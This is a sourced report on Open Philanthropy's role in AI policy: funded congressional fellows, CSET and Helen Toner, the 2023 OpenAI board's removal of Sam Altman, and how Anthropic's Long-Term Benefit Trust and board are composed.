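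In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) summarized Politico's findings that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's AI work with majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for AI developers and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw Congress toward speculative long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

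Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says its fellows work for the offices that host them. Members of Congress choose their own staff and can ignore a fellow's advice. They also hear from much richer interests. Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But unlike a lobbyist, a Horizon fellow works on a congressional office's staff. These offices have small budgets and need technical help, so when a donor pays for one kind of expert, that expertise becomes cheaper for them than any other. This can affect what Congress hears even if the donor gives no instructions.

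The effect may also outlast the funding. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that recommends the program, reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge offered this as evidence of success, which it is for a program meant to bring technical skill into government. It also means one donor's early choices will affect who holds senior AI posts for many years to come.

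In its second article, in December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which he had signed on October 30. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Shortly before the signing, Matheny, who was then also a trustee of Anthropic, told RAND's staff that their analyses had informed new export controls and a coming executive action. He said that the National Security Council and other agencies had asked for this work. That is a reasonable defense of RAND, which exists to answer such requests, but it doesn't show whether officials knew who was paying for RAND's AI research when they asked.

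The articles led to a Senate inquiry. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about staff on loan from outside organizations. The agencies had completed every action due under the executive order after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and Cruz inferred that they must have borrowed others, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he asked for details of anyone brought in this way to carry out the order. One of the letters, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites the October Politico article, so Cruz's claims do not independently confirm it. That September he asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the order and to list its relevant federal grants, according to Benton Institute's *Sen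 Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

The critics in Politico's reporting feared that funded staff would delay regulation of AI companies, while Cruz feared that they would impose so much regulation that only established companies could comply. The order gives Cruz's argument little support. Its main reporting rule applied only to models above a threshold of computing power that no publicly known model had reached, so the rule placed no burden on small developers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

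In his inquiry, Cruz also failed to distinguish between two ways of paying for staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an agency can borrow an expert from a university or nonprofit. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule, that he had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His program at CSET was also the one Hewlett had supported, so he is a poor example of someone who owed his career to a single donor. The fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy's grants raise a stronger concern, and the simplest remedy would be for each office to publish who pays its fellows.

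### Toner takes over

Toner remained at CSET throughout these disputes. She came to run a multimillion-dollar program of grants for technical research there, which continued some of her work at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she and Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's four early technical advisers, wrote an article for the Brookings Institution about the danger of using unreliable machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences. She also wrote a series of introductions to AI safety. In October 2023, while she was on OpenAI's board, she co-wrote a CSET paper that angered Sam Altman.

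Toner became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, after Murdick stepped down, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She still had that title when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, but by August CSET listed her as executive director. Her plans for 2026 included more research on the American and Chinese technology industries and on the use of AI for national security. She also wanted to expand CSET's work on the most advanced AI systems. In 2025 CSET held a private workshop on AI that automates AI research, a subject she thought policymakers had largely overlooked.

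Toner took charge just as CSET's original source of money was due to run out. The 2021 agreement with Open Philanthropy was meant to last through 2025, and Open Philanthropy is not on CSET's list of donors for that year. The relationship may not have ended, since the list covers gifts made in 2025 and the earlier grants may already have been paid in full. But Open Philanthropy had been giving CSET an average of about $15 million a year. The donors on the 2025 list gave a total of at least $2.4 million, based on the lowest figure in each donor's band, and only two of them, Craig Falls and Google.org, gave $1 million or more.

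Having more donors makes CSET less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune, but some of the new ones have a more direct interest in its research than he did. Google's charitable arm is now one of its largest supporters, and Apple and Nvidia give smaller amounts. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the export controls cover, gave less than $15,000. That is too little to influence a staff of about 50, but CSET would have to consider a large gift more carefully.

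## Helen Toner on OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

Toner spent two years on OpenAI's board while she worked at CSET. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he was back and she had agreed to leave the board. Much of the detailed evidence about the episode came out only in 2025 and 2026, when the participants testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

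### How she joined, and what it took to remove Altman

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment to its board on September 8, 2021. Altman praised her understanding of AI around the world "with an emphasis on safety", and Greg Brockman, then the chairman, praised her thinking about long-term risks. OpenAI did not say who had proposed her. Open Philanthropy's guaranteed claim to a seat had lapsed a year earlier, though Toner could be seen as Karnofsky's successor because she had worked for him there and joined the board in the same autumn that he left it.

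The board she joined controlled a fast-growing company on behalf of a charity. OpenAI says in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which Musk's lawyer quoted to Brockman at the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

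OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left that year, and the remaining six disagreed for months about whom to appoint in their place.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Voted to remove Altman | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | Returned as chief executive |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | No | Returned as president |
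| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Left the board, then left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy, CSET | Yes | Left the board |

A tied vote fails, so the six-member board needed four votes to remove Altman. He and Brockman would not have supported it, so all four other members had to agree.

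### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 Toner and two CSET colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. *Decoding Intentions* is mainly about "costly signals", which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. A company that only says it cares about safety tells outsiders very little, because a careless company could say the same without consequence.

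The paper describes four ways to make a signal costly. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. It can sink money into something at the start, such as a testing center. It can accept installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing inspections. Or it can pay a reducible cost, which it may partly recover over time, such as an investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. The paper's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models.

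The third caused the trouble. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar one. Toner and her co-authors classed this delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up possible revenue, and wrote that it avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused. They thought the system card worked less well as a signal, because the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed it.

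The comparison takes up a small part of a paper written for policymakers, and it follows from the paper's definitions. But Toner was badly placed to make it, and a colleague without the same ties to the two companies could have written the case study. She was on OpenAI's board, and her former boss, Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for most of CSET's work, had invested in Anthropic.

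Altman objected in an email. According to a New York Times report cited by Futurism, he reprimanded Toner and told her the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He had a point, since a regulator could give special weight to criticism from one of the company's own directors. Sutskever later testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and that he had at one point told Altman he supported removing Toner.

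Altman's next step hurt him more than the paper hurt Toner. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Altman told Sutskever that another board member had suggested Toner should resign. That board member, who must have been McCauley because she was the only other woman on the board, said she had never suggested it. Most complaints about Altman's honesty were hard for outside directors to check, but they could check this one by talking to each other.

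The dispute also gave directors who already doubted Altman a reason to act soon. If Toner had been removed, his remaining opponents could still have dismissed him with three votes out of five. But if he had then filled her seat with an ally, they would have had only three votes out of six, short of a majority.

### Sutskever's memo and the board's own complaints

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known AI researchers, had wanted Altman gone for much longer. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his questioning on October 1, 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year". He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which was not the case until members left in 2023.

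Toner gave the same account of how it began, testifying that a starting point was when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). She said there was no single cause, only a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

After several conversations, the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo only to the three directors, in an email designed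 to disappear, because he thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

The memo relied heavily on Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who Sutskever said had supplied most or perhaps all of the screenshots. She had also told him that Altman lost his previous job, at Y Combinator, for similar behavior. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. In another passage, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he conceded in 2025 that he did not know if the model had gone through the review.

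Sutskever had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he recalled no discussion about interviewing them. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This weakens the memo considerably, though Murati has since confirmed its main theme under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her.

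The directors also had their own complaints. Toner first described hers at length in a podcast in May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024). She said the board had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Fortune listed two further allegations: that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI, and that he had given them inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's formal safety processes. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another red flag for the board.

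The ChatGPT complaint has the best support. Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about it. She was hardly neutral, since Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and she is the mother of four of his children, but she had also been friendly enough with Altman to text him support after the firing. In OpenAI's defense, the company released ChatGPT as a "research preview" of technology it already sold to developers, and few people there expected it to be so popular. Toner saw the omission as typical. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in The Verge's coverage of the trial, quote her saying she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

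Toner also explained why candor mattered to a board responsible for safety. She said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut test for whether one is safe. Part-time directors could not assess a model themselves, so they depended on what the company's managers told them about its behavior and the checks it had passed. A chief executive who was not fully candid could leave them unable to oversee safety. McCauley similarly testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed.

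This is a strong reason to lose confidence in a chief executive. It is less clear why the directors let the problem continue for a year after ChatGPT. They could have required notice of every major launch, or hired a law firm to investigate. Toner said Altman always had an excuse that made each incident seem minor. That may be true, but it also gave the directors a reason to start keeping written records early.

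### Five days in November

The four directors voted on Thursday, November 16, according to a summary of *The Verge*'s *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. According to Toner's testimony, as Field and Lopatto report it, the directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side of the story before the vote, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor.

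On Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he had been removed. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (The Verge, 2026) and made Murati interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They hoped he would stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues soon heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup."

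The directors gave the public no examples of what Altman had done, so most employees had to choose between Altman and a board they didn't know without seeing the evidence. Murati could have helped by explaining her own part, but she did not. In testimony quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way".

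In a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer is a defensible reading of the charter, since a charity has no duty to preserve a subsidiary that is working against its purpose. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no. The board had not shown its staff anything that extreme. To people whose jobs and shares were at risk, the remark suggested that the directors did not much care what happened to them.

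Robison (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by arguing that the directors could breach their legal duties if the company fell apart. Toner thought this was wrong because the directors' first duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

On Saturday and Sunday the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic and negotiated with Altman over his return, but the talks with Altman failed at first. Murati texted him that things were going "directionally very bad" and that the board had found a "rando Twitch guy". She meant Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch, who replaced her as interim chief executive on Sunday night.

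By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had feared they would start a competitor and had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Over 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Murati also wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

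Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and a new board vetted with Nadella. LittleSis, a database of influential people, lists Toner's board service as ending on November 29.

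The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. OpenAI's structure required the board to put its mission ahead of profit, but a nonprofit board may be unable to enforce that choice if nearly everyone who does the work stands to lose by it. Better evidence might have kept some employees on the board's side, but it would not have changed their financial interests.

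### The talk of a merger with Anthropic

Sutskever's deposition is the most detailed account of the merger talk. He placed it on Saturday, November 18, or possibly Sunday. He said he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact, but the proposal was for the two companies to merge and for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call. They then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. The discussions ended "extremely briefly" afterwards.

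Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner the most of all.

Toner disputed this soon after the transcript came out. Marketing AI Institute quotes a post in which she said she "wasn't the one who made" the call with Anthropic happen, and that she disagreed with his memory that other directors supported a merger. At the trial, she said the board had discussed a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

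These accounts are closer than they seem. Toner agrees that the board considered a merger and that she was willing to consider it. Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have seen that willingness as support. The accounts do conflict over who made the first approach, but he admitted that he didn't know. Press reports in November 2023 said that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, who turned down both the job and the merger. Those reports are consistent with Toner's denial if another director contacted him.

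The board had lost its chief executive and might lose its staff, so it was reasonable to consider a merger. The charter's promise to help a safety-conscious competitor gave the idea some support, though the promise applied only to a competitor close to building artificial general intelligence. But Toner should have left this discussion to others. Her former boss's wife was on the other side of the call, and the plan would have given control of OpenAI to people who had left it three years earlier after disagreements with its leaders. Even if Toner acted fairly, the talks gave Altman's supporters good reason to doubt it.

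### The charge of an effective altruist coup

Many of Altman's supporters blamed the firing on effective altruism. They said people who feared AI had used their board seats to stop a company they thought was moving too fast. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at something similar in 2025 when she questioned Sutskever about a chain of relationships from Toner to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, his wife and Anthropic.

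The facts only partly fit the theory that effective altruists conspired to remove Altman. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, McCauley had been a trustee of a leading effective altruist charity, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. But Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes they needed. Sutskever began the discussions, supplied the main document and recommended dismissal. He had no comparable tie to effective altruism and had hardly seen either woman that year. He had also supported removing Toner from the board, which makes it less likely that he was conspiring with her.

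Sutskever's memo is even harder to reconcile with a plot on Anthropic's behalf. One of his complaints was that, years earlier, Altman had not firmly refused when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair. Murati, who supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, soon wanted Altman back.

Amodei had also recorded grievances against Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by both men, which the New Yorker called an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Former colleagues who disliked each other's plans had reached similar conclusions about Altman, which makes it less likely that a single faction invented the complaint.

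Sutskever started the process, but each director had to decide how much weight to give his evidence. Toner and McCauley may have been readier to act because they thought AI was so dangerous. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner's background probably also affected what she did after the vote, since someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will accept the loss of a valuable company more easily than most directors would.

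Calling the firing a "coup" misrepresents how it originated. It is also legally wrong, because a board that dismisses its chief executive is using its ordinary authority. Shared beliefs may help explain why two of the directors held out as the company neared collapse, but inexperience explains more of what went wrong. Sutskever, who voted for the firing, called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board being "inexperienced" in board matters.

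### OpenAI's side and the outside review

Altman denies the central accusation. He told the jury that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. KTVU reported that, under cross-examination, he conceded that he and the board had stopped trusting each other and had "a big difference of opinion". He also criticized how the directors had handled his removal.

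The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and Taylor and Summers supervised the investigation. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the old directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

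OpenAI has used the finding on safety to answer Toner, but the finding does not contradict her. She complained that directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures. She did not say that the board had discovered a dangerous product, and a board can lose trust in a chief executive before any particular model causes concern.

The review's criticism of the process is hard to dispute, and the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati supports it. Its judgment of Altman is harder to assess, because OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Zilis, however, testified that her main concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. A fuller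 report, with employees' names removed, would have done more to answer both Altman's critics and the old board's. OpenAI has since assigned safety oversight to a committee of its nonprofit's board, whose remit OpenAI Foundation describes as covering the whole organization.

### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk's lawsuit was about whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. His lawyers used the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility. Lopatto, who was in the courtroom, could not see what McCauley's testimony had to do with Musk's donations or any promises OpenAI had made to him.

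On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had two to three years to sue, depending on the claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman lied to his directors, whether they were right to dismiss him, or even whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity, since the jury ruled only on the filing deadline. The trial's main contribution to the dispute over the firing is sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, who all described a chief executive whose word they could not rely on. Their accounts were not fully independent, because Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati and the outside directors got much of theirs from him. But Murati worked with Altman every day, and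 the directors knew firsthand what he had failed to tell them. Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect the company, since he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

That is enough to conclude that the directors had reasonable grounds for losing confidence in Altman. Determining whether each accusation was true would require an inquiry that hears his response to the details, and the old board never held one. An appeal is unlikely to provide one, because its outcome would depend first on whether Musk filed his claims in time.

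## Dario Amodei and the founding and control of Anthropic

Of Open Philanthropy's early advisers, Dario Amodei has gained the most power over AI. He runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Moskovitz helped fund Anthropic at its start. The company later set up a trust to protect its mission, and all five of the first trustees had ties to Open Philanthropy.

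### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei was interested in effective giving long before he advised a grantmaker. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls sharing a car with him to a fellowship event when both were doctoral students. According to Pollard, they spent the ride discussing how to find the charitable causes that could do the most good.

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016, while he was still advising Open Philanthropy. Over the next four years he led much of the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In 2020 he, Kaplan and several colleagues published evidence that language models improve predictably with greater size, more training data and more computing power. If they were right, any company with enough money could build much more capable models, so it mattered which companies built them first and how careful those companies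 were.

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure at the end of December 2020 and said that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Seven people founded Anthropic early in 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, another of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers.

The usual explanation for the split is that the founders doubted OpenAI was developing AI for the good of humanity. The New York Times repeated this explanation in an article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with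 people he trusted and pursue his own.

Sutskever gave a less flattering account, complaining that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research. Both accounts can be true, since a researcher who distrusts his chief executive and expects AI to become dangerous has an obvious reason to want that control. But Sutskever's account suggests that the quarrel was partly about who would be in charge, and Anthropic's founders have kept firm control of their company since they started it.

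The forecast about products was badly wrong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded AI safety groups for years, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna invested their own money, so Open Philanthropy did not have to recommend a grant. Moskovitz was also a board observer, which let him attend board meetings but not vote.

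The worry that the OpenAI grant sped up AI applies more strongly to this investment, because Tallinn and Moskovitz helped a new competitor get started. The founders were well known and could probably have raised ordinary venture capital instead, though perhaps on terms that gave investors more control.

In April 2022 Anthropic announced a much larger second round of $580 million, of which roughly $500 million came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX had therefore supplied about 70 percent of the first $704 million Anthropic raised. Bankman-Fried, like Moskovitz, was a major donor to effective altruist causes. In its first two years Anthropic depended mainly on investors who shared its founders' worries about AI.

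FTX's shares reportedly carried no votes, which limited the harm to Anthropic's governance when FTX went bankrupt that November. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the bankruptcy estate held about 8 percent of the company and sold it to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. That figure appears to cover only the larger of two sales that year, which together brought in about $1.3 billion. The estate made a profit, but at a $1.5 trillion valuation the holding would probably be worth tens of billions. Eight percent would be $120 billion, though later share issues would have reduced FTX's percentage considerably.

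### Where Moskovitz's stake went

The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 was worth billions by the time Anthropic went public. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer deals with the couple's personal gain, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises. If the nonprofit funds grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, groups that study or criticize Anthropic may depend on money that grows with Anthropic's success. Outsiders can't judge how serious this is without knowing which nonprofit holds the shares and what it funds.

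Moskovitz has become a critic of Anthropic. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the Times, adding that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. His criticism is awkward for Anthropic because he knew the company well and had invested for the reasons its founders gave. But he has little power to act on his view, because he has only ever been a nonvoting observer.

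### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

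Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that, according to experts who spoke to the Associated Press, Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, so the public has no direct remedy.

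Much therefore depends on who chooses the directors. In 2023 Anthropic gave part of that choice to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company created a special class of shares for them, Class T, at the close of its third major funding round. These shares pay no profits and have no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but they let the trust elect and remove certain directors. That power grew in stages, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

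The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. This protects the trust from investors, who have no say in who joins it, but it also means like-minded trustees could keep appointing people who agree with them.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model's release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace the directors they elected with people who would stop it. The trust receives advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the notice is meant to give the trust time to act through its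 directors.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the trust agreement. In early October 2026 loops could only presume that investors had some way to dissolve the trust, and urged Anthropic to release the agreement. Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal called the trust opaque in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic published the agreement on October 26 as an exhibit to its filing.

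Anthropic should have done this in 2023. It had been citing the trust as a reason to believe its promises, and outsiders could not tell how easily someone might override it.

### The first trustees

All five of the original trustees had some connection to Open Philanthropy or its parent organization, GiveWell:

| First trustee | Position in 2023 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | President of RAND | Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, which he founded, and funded RAND's AI work |
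| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Open Philanthropy had given Evidence Action more than $100 million |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy; married to Ajeya Cotra, who worked there on AI |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures' American arm | Three years at Open Philanthropy, partly as chief of staff |

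When Anthropic named them, a commenter in an online discussion was surprised to see "the Open Philanthropy network taking all of the powerful roles". Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, was also on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

Anthropic wanted trustees who took the risks of AI seriously and had run organizations, and few people met both conditions in 2023. The chosen trustees' backgrounds also varied more than the list of connections suggests. Bahl and Shah worked on global health, and Matheny had run an intelligence research agency. None of the connections gave a trustee shares in Anthropic.

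The commenter was still right. Anthropic had created the trust to be independent of its investors, and Moskovitz was an investor. He was also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, on which Evidence Action and RAND's AI program relied heavily. Matheny and Bahl could therefore be "financially disinterested" in Anthropic while the organizations they led depended on one of its shareholders. Moskovitz apparently cared more about the company's safety than its profits, so he was unlikely to pressure the trustees to put profit first. The greater danger was that five people from one circle would share the founders' assumptions, including that a careful company should build frontier AI at all.

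Two of the original trustees soon left because they couldn't combine the role with government work. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy research, two months after RAND helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, which would test Anthropic's models.

### What later appointments changed

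Later trustees and directors came mostly from outside the network. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, are now trustees, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters article. Fontaine's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, but its other donors include governments and large companies. Shah chairs the trust. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026, so at most two of the original trustees were still serving then.

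The board changed even more. Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, replaced Muehlhauser in 2024 as the trust's first appointee. By October 2026 the seven seats stood as follows:

| Director | Background | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president and board chair | Common shareholders |
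| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | Kreps left in May 2026 | The trust |

Daniela Amodei, through her marriage, and her brother Dario are the only directors with an obvious tie to Open Philanthropy. That largely answers the 2023 objection, but the new appointments are weak on AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Bernanke, Fontaine and Shah are experts in economics, national security and global health, and Christiano was the last trustee known mainly for technical work on AI safety.

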